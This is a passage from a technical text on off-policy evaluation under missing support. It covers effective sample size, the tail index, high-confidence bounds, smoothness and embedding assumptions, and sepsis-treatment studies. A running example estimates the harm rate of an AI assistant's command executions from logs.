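The first three methods count missing outcomes as zero, but differ in how much they drop. State and action weighting drops only the executions, while per-decision weighting also drops everything that follows an execution.

This advantage comes from assuming that an execution changes nothing for later requests. With that assumption, the worst-case interval for Log A runs from 0.08 to 2.08 harms per task. Without it, any request after an execution might do harm, and the interval runs from 0.035 to 12.1. A careful evaluator would hesitate to assume this, because a command can delete files or change settings that later requests depend on. Including the machine's condition in the state would make the Markov assumption more plausible, but the log would then contain no records from the states that only an execution can produce.

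### Visiting frequencies without an upper limit

Even with every action supported, small differences between policies can accumulate into large differences in where they lead, and ω may have no upper limit, as in the earlier example of the queue. The capped estimator of Mehrabi and Wager is doubly robust. It combines an estimated ω with an estimated Q-function, and its cap on ω rises with the length of the record. The parameter δ in their weak-overlap condition, which is larger when large values of ω are rarer, determines how fast the error shrinks. For a single record of T steps, the mean squared error is of order

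- 1/T if δ > 1,
- (log T)/T if δ = 1,
- T^(−2δ/(1+δ)) if δ < 1,

or of the order of the product of the two fitted functions' mean squared errors, if that is larger.

They also show that weak overlap holds with δ = 1/(ζt₀) if no single-step action ratio exceeds e^ζ and, under either policy, the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/t₀) with each step. If no ratio exceeds 2 and t₀ is 5 steps, δ is about 0.29 and the squared error shrinks like T^(−0.45). The record would then have to be 22 times as long to halve the typical error, compared with four times as long in the ordinary case. An earlier result by Hu and Wager implies that no estimator can guarantee a faster rate from these assumptions alone.

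The theorem specifies how slowly the influence of a system's past can fade before the log becomes much less useful. If that influence fades within a step or two, the error shrinks at the ordinary rate, even though ω is unbounded. Capping reduced the error considerably in the simulations, but they are less informative about practice because both the capped and uncapped estimators used the exact ω. The theory also requires bounded action ratios, so it doesn't cover actions that the old policy never took.

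### Good coverage and a correct linear model

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that even with a correct model in place of weights, evaluation can require a very large number of records. Each state and action has a known list of d features, a vector of length at most 1. They assume that the Q-function of every policy, not just the target policy, is exactly linear in these features. They also assume that the logged features vary equally in all directions at each step, which is the best coverage possible in this sense. Under these assumptions, any method may still need on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory.

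The proof constructs a process that is hard to evaluate. With d = 8, each step has four ordinary states and one special state. The log covers the ordinary states evenly and never includes the special one. The special state's features are half the sum of four ordinary feature vectors, so by linearity its value is twice that of taking a certain action in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the doubling repeats at every step. Over ten steps, a difference at the end grows by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

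At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1. In one world the average reward is 0 and the policy's value is 0, while in the other the average reward is 1/1,024 and the policy's value is 1. All other logged records look the same in both worlds, so the evaluator has to detect a difference of about a thousandth in the average reward, which takes on the order of a million records. With twenty steps, it takes on the order of a trillion.

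The log has good coverage of the features but no support for the special states. Missing data alone does not explain the result, because the same assumptions suffice when H = 1. In that case, ordinary regression predicts any point accurately from a moderate number of records, even if the log does not contain that point, because well-spread data determine a linear function well. This extrapolation becomes useless when each step's estimate is used to compute the next.

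Wang, Foster and Kakade give two conditions that prevent this. The first is that the logged features differ little from those the target policy would meet one step later. Suppose that, in every direction, the mean square of the next-step features is at most C times that of the logged features. Their bound on the squared error of a backward regression, a linear form of fitted Q-evaluation, contains the product of the C's for all the steps. If C is 1.2 at each step, the product is 38 after 20 steps and 83 million after 100, so it grows exponentially, as trajectory weights can. The second condition is *completeness*, which means that for any linear function used as the next step's value estimate, the quantity the regression has to predict is also linear in the features. This is a much stronger requirement than a linear Q-function, and it can't be verified from a log for states the log doesn't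 contain.

The lower bound describes a worst case, and ordinary problems may be far easier. It rules out a general guarantee that assumes only well-spread features and a correct linear form.

### Tests in simulated environments

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) compared how 33 methods behave outside the worst case, using eight simulated environments. These ranged from small graphs with episodes of a few steps to Enduro, an Atari driving game with episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers varied the length of the episodes, the randomness of the environment, the amount of data, how much the two policies differed and the quality of the state description. They found each target policy's true value by running it 10,000 times, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

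No method was consistently best. MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation as its model came within 10% of the best result in 30.0% of the conditions, fitted Q-evaluation alone in 23.7%, and Liu and colleagues' state weighting in 19.0%. Among the methods that only weight rewards, the self-normalised per-decision version usually did best. State weighting was much better than those methods on long episodes, but it could do badly when the states were images.

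Adding weights to a model consistently improved accuracy when data were plentiful or the model was badly wrong, as when the experimenters hid part of the state. But when data were scarce, the environment was random or the propensities were estimated, fitted models alone were often more accurate. This is to be expected, because the correction multiplies random transitions by Wₜ. In Enduro, however, no model-based or regression method convincingly beat averaging the logged rewards, which ignores the target policy.

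Voloshin and colleagues tested separately how longer episodes and less overlap at each step affect the estimates. They started from short episodes with similar policies. Lengthening the episodes increased the error about 10 times. Keeping the episodes short but making the policies more different, until the largest possible trajectory weight matched that of the long episodes, increased the error about 100 times. The largest trajectory weight is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a short task with one very unusual action can be harder than a long one with many slightly unusual actions.

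The researchers kept every policy random to give all these logs full support, and they listed missing coverage as a topic for future benchmarks. Their rankings therefore don't apply to Log A. Their suite complemented DOPE, a contemporary benchmark that used continuous control tasks. A later benchmark, *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), is a simulated decision process built from real medical data. With such a simulation, researchers can check an estimate exactly, but only against the simulated patients.

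### Sepsis treatment

The best-known use of these methods on real records concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ dysfunction. Doctors in intensive care treat it with repeatedly adjusted doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from hospital records. The training data covered 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The system divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block and suggests a dose of fluid and of a vasopressor. The evidence for its policy came from off-policy evaluation, with the doctors' decisions as the log.

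Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined how far such evaluations can be trusted. The co-authors included Komorowski and Aldo Faisal, two of the AI Clinician's developers. The team learned its own policy from similar records, also with 750 states and four-hour blocks. The policy recommended one of 25 dose combinations in each block. The only reward came at the end, +100 for survival or −100 for death, so per-decision weighting could not shorten the product.

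A deterministic policy gives a trajectory a non-zero weight only if the doctors' actions matched the policy's in every block. If they matched 70% of the time, independently in each block, they would match throughout an average stay of 13 blocks in about 1% of cases. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had a non-zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. The usual formula also accounts for unequal weights, so it can't give a larger number and would probably give a smaller one.

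Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks. A shorter stay includes fewer decisions on which the doctors and the policy could differ, so the method selects patients who left intensive care or died quickly. The same problem arose with the deterministic policy closest to existing practice, which always chooses the doctors' most common action in each state. It matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 blocks.

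Without self-normalisation, the resulting estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Self-normalised per-decision weighting gave plausible numbers, but it ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others. The patients who had received neither were mostly at low risk, and the log has almost no severely ill patients who went untreated. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* makes the same point about withholding treatment from critical patients, and adds that human doctors' propensities aren't known.

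Using a model introduced a different error. For patients with a 21% mortality rate and stays of average length, the discounted value of the doctors' policy is about 30, and it would be about 50 if nobody died. The fitted model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. The self-normalised doubly robust estimator made the learned policy look better than the doctors', but this advantage disappeared when the team removed the model. Much of it probably came from the model's overestimate.

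The Markov assumption was also doubtful. A clustering algorithm defined the states by grouping patients by their current measurements, without their history. The learned policy also depended heavily on the clustering. When the team repeated it with different random starting points, using 100 states, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices.

Some researchers had avoided these difficulties with a simpler check. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose given, and found that mortality was lowest where the two agreed. But Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a policy that recommends random doses and for one that never treats. The curves are similar because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small compared with the largest ones given.

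They advised researchers to consider only treatments with enough records, and only policies close to what doctors already do. A policy that leaves the doctor a choice among several treatments is also easier to evaluate, because more trajectories then have non-zero weights. Several of the same authors, including Komorowski and Faisal, published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* as a comment in *Nature Medicine* in 2019.

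Later studies have more data, but their effective sample sizes are still small after weighting. *Smart Imitator* reports an effective sample size of 37,915 for the clinicians' own policy and between 80 and 1,266 for seven learned ones. The policy with the highest estimated value had 860, or 2.3% of the clinicians' figure. The best competing method had a higher estimated value than the clinicians, with an effective sample size of 80. These sample sizes are larger than 25, but a few more deaths among 80 effective patients could easily change a ranking based on them.

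The 2025 OVISS study used records from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin in septic shock. According to *ABC'S of AI*, the study projected that following the model would lower the odds of death by 19%. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to steroids, with one decision every 24 hours. Longer steps mean fewer factors in a trajectory's weight, since 13 four-hour steps cover only a little over two daily ones. But a daily record can't fully describe a patient whose condition and treatment both change within hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines the choice of step length.

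The AI Clinician's developers have looked for other kinds of evidence. As part of an assessment of its safety, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. This doesn't estimate mortality, but specific dangerous recommendations are easier to look for than a difference in survival. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that the outputs of most such algorithms are "hypothesis-generating rather than prescriptive" and calls for prospective evaluation before they guide bedside treatment.

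## Warning signs and confidence intervals

An effective sample size of 80 is a good reason to distrust the estimated value of a sepsis policy. A large effective sample size is much weaker evidence that an estimate is sound. The usual formula, which Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, attribute to a 1992 proposal by Kong, is

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and is about 1 when one weight dwarfs the others. It is typically about 840 for Log B, or 8% of its records, and about 4,300 for Log A, or 43%. By this measure, Log A is about five times as informative as Log B, even though it contains no executions and Log B contains ten.

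The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights of recorded actions. Log B has a lower effective sample size because it contains executions, each with a weight of 100, while Log A contains none. The number of executions in Log B also depends on chance. With five executions, its effective sample size is about 1,300, and with fifteen it is about 650, so the log with fewer executions looks better even though it is less informative.

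The formula also ignores the outcomes. For estimating harm, Log B is worth only about 116 live requests, not 840.

| | Log A | Log B | Log C, no executions (99% of logs) | Log C, one execution (1% of logs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 4,300 | 840 | 4,300 | 1.2 |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 0.04% | 1% | 0.04% | 92% |
| Average weight | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10.9 |

### How many records are enough

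Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule that accurate estimates take about e^D records is easiest to understand for sequences. One of their examples has the same weights as a 100-step task in which the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at each step, and the target policy picks the first action 70% of the time. A typical trajectory of the target policy contains that action about 70 times and has a weight of e^8.2, or about 3,700. The old policy is about 3,700 times less likely to produce such a trajectory, so the log needs thousands of records before it is likely to cover what the target policy typically does.

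The mean squared weight in this example is 2.8 million. Most of it comes from trajectories that take the first action about 84 times, which are rare even under the target policy. A variance-based calculation therefore greatly overestimates the data needed. The estimate e^D is also imprecise, because the theorem allows for the usual variation in the logarithm of the weight. Here that variation is a factor of almost 50 in either direction, so the number of records needed could be anywhere from about 80 to 180,000.

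For the assistant's single decisions, the rule can be badly misleading. In Log C, e^D is about 4, because nine tenths of the target policy's decisions have small weights. The version for rare events, which uses only the target policy's harmful records, gives about 770,000. This is far more realistic, but the evaluator can't calculate it without knowing the harm rates.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that one can also start from the length of the log and work out how much the target policy may differ from the logging policy. If the target policy executed in 1% of its decisions instead of 10%, and refused in the other 9%, the effective sample size of Log B would rise from 840 to about 4,800.

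### Why the calculated variance is a poor test

Analysts often accept an estimate once its calculated variance falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any small tolerance, there is a log length at which an estimate will probably pass this test, whatever the two policies are. Some pairs of policies need far longer logs than others, so the test must accept some estimates that are still wrong. This is an objection in principle, because the proof only guarantees that the length is at most about 10³⁰³ records for a tolerance of 0.1. But the problem also occurs at ordinary lengths. In the coin-toss example, the calculated standard error stayed fairly small for logs of up to a million records, including lengths at which the estimate was far from the truth.

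One suggested alternative is to check the largest weight's share of the total weight. The evaluator simulates many logs of the same length, calculates the share in each, and averages the shares. The average should be below some threshold, such as 0.01. A small average is necessary for accuracy, but whether it is sufficient depends on the problem. In the coin-toss example, this diagnostic correctly identified the logs that were too short.

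It fails for the assistant. The average share is 0.0100 for Log B and 0.0096 for Log C, so Log C does slightly better. Nearly all of Log C's average comes from the 1% of logs that contain an execution, so an evaluator with only one log would usually see a share of 0.0004. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which a single outcome has half of the target's probability but is so rare in the log that it usually doesn't appear.

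### The average weight

The expected average weight falls short of 1 by the unsupported mass. Sachdeva and colleagues use this shortfall to estimate that mass without access to the old policy beyond the logged propensities. In Log A the average weight is 0.90 with a standard error of 0.01, a clear sign that support is missing.

Log C also usually gives an average of 0.90, with the same calculated standard error, although the old policy could execute and the expected average is exactly 1. The true standard error is about 1.0, because one log in a hundred gives an average of 10.9. An evaluator who concluded from an average of 0.90 that the old policy could not execute would be technically wrong but would still treat the log correctly.

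Sachdeva and colleagues prove a guarantee for this check that depends on the smallest non-zero propensity. To estimate the unsupported mass to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 74,000 records when that propensity is 0.1, as in Log A, and about 7 × 10¹⁴ when it is one in a million, as in Log C. These numbers are conservative, as Log A's much smaller standard error shows. In their experiments, the sum of the average weight and the unsupported mass got closer to 1 as the logs grew. But they had set all propensities below 0.01 to zero, so none of those logs resembled Log C.

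Noise can make a small gap in support hard to detect. The average weight in Log B has a standard error of 0.03. With weights that variable, detecting an unsupported mass of 0.01 would take more than 400,000 records.

Errors in the estimated propensities can also cancel the shortfall in the average weight. Suppose the evaluator of Log A estimates the propensities as 0.92 for refusing and 0.08 for answering, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.1. The average weight is then 0.99, which is within sampling error of 1, so the evaluator can't tell from it that a tenth of the target policy's decisions are missing.

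### The tail index

When there are many contexts or long trajectories, the weights take many different values, and the pattern among the largest ones contains information about even larger ones that the log lacks. Above a high threshold u, many distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto curve,

P(w > u + z | w > u) ≈ (1 + kz/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and k is the *tail index*. For positive k, moments of the weights are finite only up to order 1/k. The mean squared weight is therefore finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean itself is finite if k is below 1.

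*Pareto-smoothed importance sampling* uses this curve both to diagnose the weights and to stabilise them. For a log of n records, Vehtari and colleagues fit the curve to the largest 3√n weights, or the largest fifth if that is fewer. They replace these weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, none of them above the largest original weight, and then use the self-normalised estimator. The software warns the user if the estimated k exceeds

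min(1 − 1/log₁₀ n, 0.7).

The limit on k is 0.5 for 100 records and 0.67 for 1,000. It reaches 0.7 at a little over 2,000 records and stays there. Values of k between 0.5 and 0.7 are acceptable in longer logs because smoothing the weights gives the estimator a finite variance, though it adds some bias. In simulations with exponential distributions, smoothed weights always had a smaller typical error than raw weights. They also had a smaller error than weights with a simple cap in all but one setting.

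In the earlier queue example, k is 0.26 if the new policy keeps the server busy 60% of the time, 0.68 at 80%, and 0.85 at 90%. At 80%, a long log would still pass the check even though the mean squared weight is infinite.

Estimates can be unreliable even when the weights have a finite upper limit. Vehtari and colleagues warn that the limit can be so high, as with the weights of long trajectories, that the estimator behaves in practice like one with infinite variance. The estimated k can reveal this because it is calculated from the recorded weights rather than their theoretical limit.

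It can't detect an action that is absent from the log and unlike the actions in it. In Log A and most versions of Log C, the 300 largest weights all equal 4, so there is no tail to fit. An execution in Log C would have a weight 25,000 times as large, which can't be inferred from the other weights. Even in Log B the method fits poorly, because about 290 of the 300 largest weights equal 4 and about ten equal 100.

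### When the usual interval is too narrow

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 estimated standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent contributions is approximately normal if their variance is finite. But when a few contributions dominate the average, the approximation is good only with many records.

In Log B, where a few harmful executions dominate the IPS estimate, the interval contains the true harm rate about 86% of the time. Almost all the misses occur in logs without a harmful execution. The interval contains the true rate in about one of every 500 logs for Log C, and practically never for Log A. Longer logs would eventually correct the intervals for B and C.

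If k is between 0.5 and 1, however, the error of the raw weighted average does not become normally distributed, no matter how much data there is. The error stays skewed and shrinks only in proportion to n^(k−1). In the queue example, halving it takes about nine times as many records when the new policy keeps the server busy 80% of the time, and almost a hundred times as many at 90%.

Many analysts instead use the bootstrap, which resamples the log's records to create new logs and measures how much the estimate varies across them. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) recommends bootstrap intervals when data are scarce, because exact guarantees can require a prohibitive amount of data, but notes that these intervals are approximate. If the original log contains no harmful executions, the resampled logs won't either, so the bootstrap doesn't help in the most dangerous case.

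### Bounds that allow for heavy tails

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give up the normal approximation and calculate a lower bound on the target policy's value that holds with a chosen probability for a log of any length. They scale the total reward of each trajectory to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the trajectory's weight. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, would give a valid bound by subtracting

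b · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

from the average, where b is the largest possible weighted reward and δ is the permitted chance of error. But b can be enormous. In a 20-step simulation of a car climbing out of a valley, it was about 10^9.4, although the largest value in 100,000 trajectories was about 316. The resulting 95% bound was −5.8 million, for a quantity that can't be negative.

Their solution is to cap every weighted reward at some value c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

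V(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c · ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The largest possible weighted reward no longer appears in the bound. A high cap makes the last term large, and a low one reduces the average too much. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose the cap, c, using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. In the car simulation, the bound was 0.154, not far below the average weighted reward of 0.191.

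They also tested the method on an advertising simulator trained on data from a large company's website. Over 20 steps, the old policy produced about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086. With two million trajectories, the lower bound on the new policy's clicks per user was 0.077, just high enough to establish an improvement at 95% confidence. The website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so collecting that many trajectories might take a week or two, but few hospitals could collect so much data.

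### Which bounds survive missing support

Thomas and colleagues' method doesn't require shared support. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so leaving out unsupported actions can only lower the expected average. A lower bound on reward therefore stays valid, but an upper bound may not.

To get an upper limit on the harm rate, the evaluator should count harmless outcomes as 1, calculate a lower bound on the safety rate and subtract it from 1. For Log A, with c = 4 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is typically 0.865, which gives an upper limit on harm of 0.135. This is the top of the worst-case interval, 0.104, plus an allowance for sampling error. The limit is valid, though far above the true rate of 0.024.

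If harmful outcomes count as 1 instead, the method gives a lower limit on harm, which can show that a policy is too dangerous but not that it is safe. An upper limit calculated from weighted harms covers only the supported actions. For Log A, the normal approximation would put this upper limit at about 0.006, a quarter of the true harm rate.

The limit for Log B is about 0.13, hardly better than for Log A. The best cap is again about 4, which reduces each execution's weight from 100 to 4, so the ten executions have almost no effect on the limit.

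### Ten executions without harm

An evaluator can learn more from these ten executions by analysing them separately. If each execution does harm with probability q, the chance that all ten are harmless is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% at q = 0.26. If a log contains ten executions and all are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is therefore about 26%. The true rate in the example is 20%, and at that rate all ten executions would be harmless in about one in nine such logs.

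The next table extends the calculation to logs that contain harmful executions, using the exact binomial limit. The third column is that limit times 0.1, the target policy's probability of executing, plus 0.004 for answers. It ignores the uncertainty about answers, which is much smaller.

| Harmful executions out of ten | Upper limit for an execution | Upper limit for the target policy | Limit from the normal approximation |
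|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.055 | 0.047 |

The largest difference is in the first row, where the normal approximation gives a limit far below the true rate. When a log contains no executions, the upper limit on the harm rate per execution is 100%, and the calculation returns the top of the worst-case interval. Lowering the per-execution limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless executions, or 300,000 records from the policy behind Log B.

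These limits assume that the logged executions resemble those the target policy would make. Hidden causes can violate that assumption and make the limits invalid, no matter how many executions the log contains.

### Inference under weak overlap

With the capped doubly robust estimators for sequences of decisions, a confidence interval can narrow at the usual 1/√n rate only if the mean squared weight is finite. The bounds of Susmann and colleagues are an alternative when a few very large weights would dominate the estimate.

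Beh and colleagues prove that if harm is much rarer in the log than under the target policy, the log will probably contain no harmful records at some lengths where a live test would be accurate. For harmful executions in Log C, this happens at about 16,000 records. A live test of that size would contain about 320 harmful executions, but the log would have a 0.3% chance of containing any.

### An order of checks

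The order of the checks matters, because the weights look best when the actions with the largest weights are missing.

1. Compare the two policies before looking at any outcomes. If the log contains the old policy's probability for every action, add up the target policy's probabilities for the actions whose probability was zero. If it contains only the propensities of the chosen actions, use the average weight.
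2. Use the weights to estimate something already known. The target policy executes in 10% of its decisions, so giving each execution an outcome of 1 and everything else 0 should produce an IPS estimate of about 0.1. Log B gives 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03. Log A and nearly every version of Log C give 0, even if wrong propensities have pushed the overall average weight back to 1.
3. Count the records of each action that could do serious harm. An action with no records needs the worst-case interval, whatever its propensity, and one with a handful needs an exact limit like those in the table.
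4. Calculate the effective sample size, the largest weight's share and the tail index. Bad values are grounds for rejecting the estimate, but good ones say nothing about absent actions.
5. Repeat the IPS estimate with safety coded as 1 instead of harm. A difference larger than sampling error, such as 0.004 against 0.104 in Log A, means that the estimate depends on how the method fills in missing outcomes. Take the upper limit on harm from the version that counts safe outcomes.

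## Assumptions that can stand in for missing support

An evaluator who finds from these checks that the log lacks an action can either report the worst-case interval or make an assumption that connects the missing outcomes to recorded ones. For Log A, the target policy's harm rate is 0.004 + 0.1h, where h is the unknown harm rate of executing, so any such assumption restricts h.

| Assumption about executing | Harm rate of the target policy |
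|---|---|
| None | 0.004 to 0.104 |
| At least as harmful as answering | 0.005 to 0.104 |
| Harm rate within 0.25 of answering's | 0.004 to 0.030 |
| Harm rate within 0.05 of answering's | 0.004 to 0.010 |
| Same harm rate as answering | 0.005 |

The true rate is 0.024, so the last two assumptions give wrong answers, and an evaluator can't detect this from the log. The logged harm rates are 0 for refusing and 0.01 for answering. An evaluator who used those two rates to judge how much actions differ would probably think a margin of 0.05 generous, but the real difference is 0.19.

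It is often more useful to run the calculation backwards, from an acceptable harm rate to the largest h it allows. If an operator would accept a harm rate of 0.02, h can be at most 0.16, so the operator has to ask whether executing could plausibly be more than 0.15 worse than answering. An engineer who knows the commands may have a view on that even without records.

### Outcomes that change gradually

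Khan and colleagues make an assumption of this kind about contexts instead of actions. They suppose that the expected outcome of an action changes only gradually between similar contexts:

|m(x, a) − m(x′, a)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d measures the distance between two contexts and the evaluator chooses the constant L. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz. The action needs support in at least some contexts, so the assumption can't help with Log A.

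In another version of the example, the older assistant knew each machine's sensitivity score s, which ranges from 0 to 1. It sometimes executed commands on machines with scores up to 0.5, but never on machines with higher scores. Scores are spread evenly, the target policy executes equally often on every machine, and the harm rate of executing is 0.6s², which averages 0.20 as before. Answers and supported executions contribute 0.0065 to the target policy's harm rate. The unsupported mass is 0.05, so the worst-case interval runs from 0.0065 to 0.0565.

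At the cut-off, an execution does harm 15% of the time. Under the smoothness assumption, the harm rate at a higher score s must be within L(s − 0.5) of 0.15, and between 0 and 1. With L = 1.2, the bounds on the target policy's harm rate are 0.0074 and 0.029. With L = 0.6, they are 0.0084 and 0.0215, which exclude the true value of 0.024. An evaluator who measured L from the log would still choose 0.6, because it is the steepest slope in the recorded region, and would get bounds that are too narrow because the curve is steeper beyond that region.

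With many context variables, Khan and colleagues find the two ends of the interval with a pair of linear programs. One assigns outcomes to the unsupported contexts so as to make the policy value as small as possible, and the other makes it as large as possible. Both must respect the smoothness condition and agree with a fitted outcome model wherever the action has support. Solving such a program for n records by general methods can take on the order of n⁵ operations. Here there is a shortcut, because the lowest possible outcome in an unsupported context x is simply

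max over supported contexts x′ of [ m̂(x′, a) − L · d(x, x′) ],

or the outcome's lower limit if that is higher. Unsupported contexts place no further restrictions on each other, since a detour through one of them is never shorter than the direct route to a supported context. The calculation therefore takes about n² operations. As the log grows, the result converges to the narrowest interval that the assumption allows.

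The estimated ends of this interval converge slowly. With d context variables and n records, the mean squared error of each end shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(d+2)), so with five variables, halving the typical error takes about 128 times as many records. The ends of the worst-case interval converge at the ordinary rate because they don't depend on the outcome at any particular point.

The researchers tested the method on 1,299 records from a yeast dataset, treating the four classes as actions and a correct guess as the reward. The target policy drew its guesses from a fitted model's probabilities, and the logging policy did the same after setting probabilities below 0.05 to zero. With L = 1, the programs had a solution in 79% of samples of 1,000 records but in no sample of 3,000 or more, because the fitted model varied faster than L allowed. With L = 3, they always had a solution, and the share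 of intervals that came within 0.01 of the true value rose from 65% at 1,000 records to 97% at 10,000. For the worst-case interval, whose assumption holds by construction, the shares were 75% and 99% at the same sample sizes. Most of the shortfall in small samples was therefore ordinary sampling error, which these intervals don't account for.

A large sample can thus show that a value of L is too small, but only in the region with records. A value that the data don't rule out may still be a very weak assumption. For example, all the yeast variables lie between 0 and 1, and L = 5 allows the chance of a correct guess to go from 0 to 1 when a single variable changes by 0.2.

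Their other test used an hour of the randomised Yahoo! log. In the simulated old policy, users with a low value of one feature saw only the more promising half of the articles, and everyone else saw a random article. The target policies applied the restriction to fewer users, which left 4.3% to 16.8% of the records without overlap. A fitted model alone overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the smoothness intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case ones, and for larger L they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the fully random data.

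Khan and colleagues advise against committing to one value of L. In the Yahoo! example, an operator who required a click rate of at least 4.5% could deploy one of the policies if L was at most 0.5, and could then judge whether an L that small was believable. They also warn that the answer depends on how one measures distance. With very many variables, most contexts are far apart and the bounds become loose. For a categorical variable, such as a machine's operating system, there may be no meaningful distance between values.

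The assumption is most doubtful when someone chose the boundary of the recorded region for a reason. If operators kept the older assistant off machines scoring above 0.5 because those machines hold customer data, the harm rate may jump where the records end.

### Confidence intervals for smoothness bounds

Estimates of these intervals' endpoints converge too slowly for the usual confidence intervals to apply. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, avoid this problem by accepting a slightly wider interval. They study policies that adjust each person's existing treatment, for example by cutting every pesticide exposure by 20%. The analyst defines a region where the data are adequate and estimates outcomes there as usual. For each person whom the policy would move to a point outside the region, the analyst picks a comparison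 point inside it, called an anchor. The analyst then assumes that the outcome at the outside point differs from the outcome at the anchor by at most L times the distance between the two points.

The nearest anchor gives the narrowest interval of this kind. But the nearest anchors all lie on the region's boundary, where there are practically no records, so reweighting the data cannot estimate the average outcome there. Koo and colleagues therefore move each anchor slightly inside the region. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid again, provided the analyst fixes the region and L in advance. Anchors closer to the boundary give tighter bounds but less stable estimates, so the method combines several displacements and widens the intervals to account for the choice of displacement.

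In simulations, the policy cut one of two treatments by 30%. Nominal 95% intervals from a standard estimator that extrapolated beyond the data contained the true value in as few as 60% of samples, and coverage didn't steadily improve with more data. The new intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every reported setting. Their coverage was still 97% when L was set to half its correct value and 93% when it was set to a quarter.

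That tolerance depends on how the outcome changes with distance from the region. The bounds allow for an outcome that worsens as fast as possible the whole way out, and most outcomes don't, so there is usually some slack. When harm increases steadily with distance, as it does on the sensitive machines, there is little slack, and half the correct constant was too small.

The researchers also reanalysed data on pesticides and high blood pressure from 259 participants in a Californian study of mothers and children. Cutting all seven classes of pesticide by the same percentage kept at least 97% of the participants inside the region. Cutting only neonicotinoids, whose levels are closely tied to those of other classes, moved a quarter of them outside it at a 5% reduction and nearly half at 20%. The standard method estimated a protective effect of cutting neonicotinoids at every reduction, and its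 estimates appeared more precise for larger reductions. The bounds showed a protective effect only for reductions below 5%, where it was negligible, even though L was set so that the risk could change by only 15 percentage points per standard deviation.

The theory's guarantee does not cover these intervals, because the researchers used the same records to define the region and to estimate outcomes. Intervals that did have the guarantee were four to twenty-eight times as wide, too wide to be informative. With 259 people and eight continuous variables, it is hard even to tell where the data are adequate.

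### Actions that share features

Distance is one way to express that two actions are alike. Another is to list their features. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, weight each record by the features e of its action instead of by the action itself:

w(x, e) = p(e|x, π)/p(e|x, π0),

where p(e|x, π) is the probability that an action drawn from policy π has those features. Suppose that the old assistant deleted temporary files with one command and the new assistant uses another command that does the same thing. The new command has no support, but the feature "deletes temporary files" does.

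The estimate is unbiased if the old policy has some chance of producing every combination of action features that the target policy produces, and if an action affects the outcome only through those features. Describing actions more coarsely makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder, because the description leaves out more of what affects the outcome.

In Log A, answering and executing look the same if the only feature is whether the assistant does anything at all. The target policy acts half the time and the old policy a tenth of the time, so each answer gets a weight of 5 and the estimate is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005. This matches the last row of the table at the start of this section, where executing is exactly as harmful as answering. Adding the feature "can change files" would separate the two actions, but the old policy never took an action with that feature.

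If the logs contain many different actions, the evaluator can test a description of actions by their features by checking whether actions with the same features have similar outcomes. Passing this test gives some reason to trust the description for a new action that closely resembles several logged ones, but not for an action that can do something no logged action can.

### Rankings from a deterministic system

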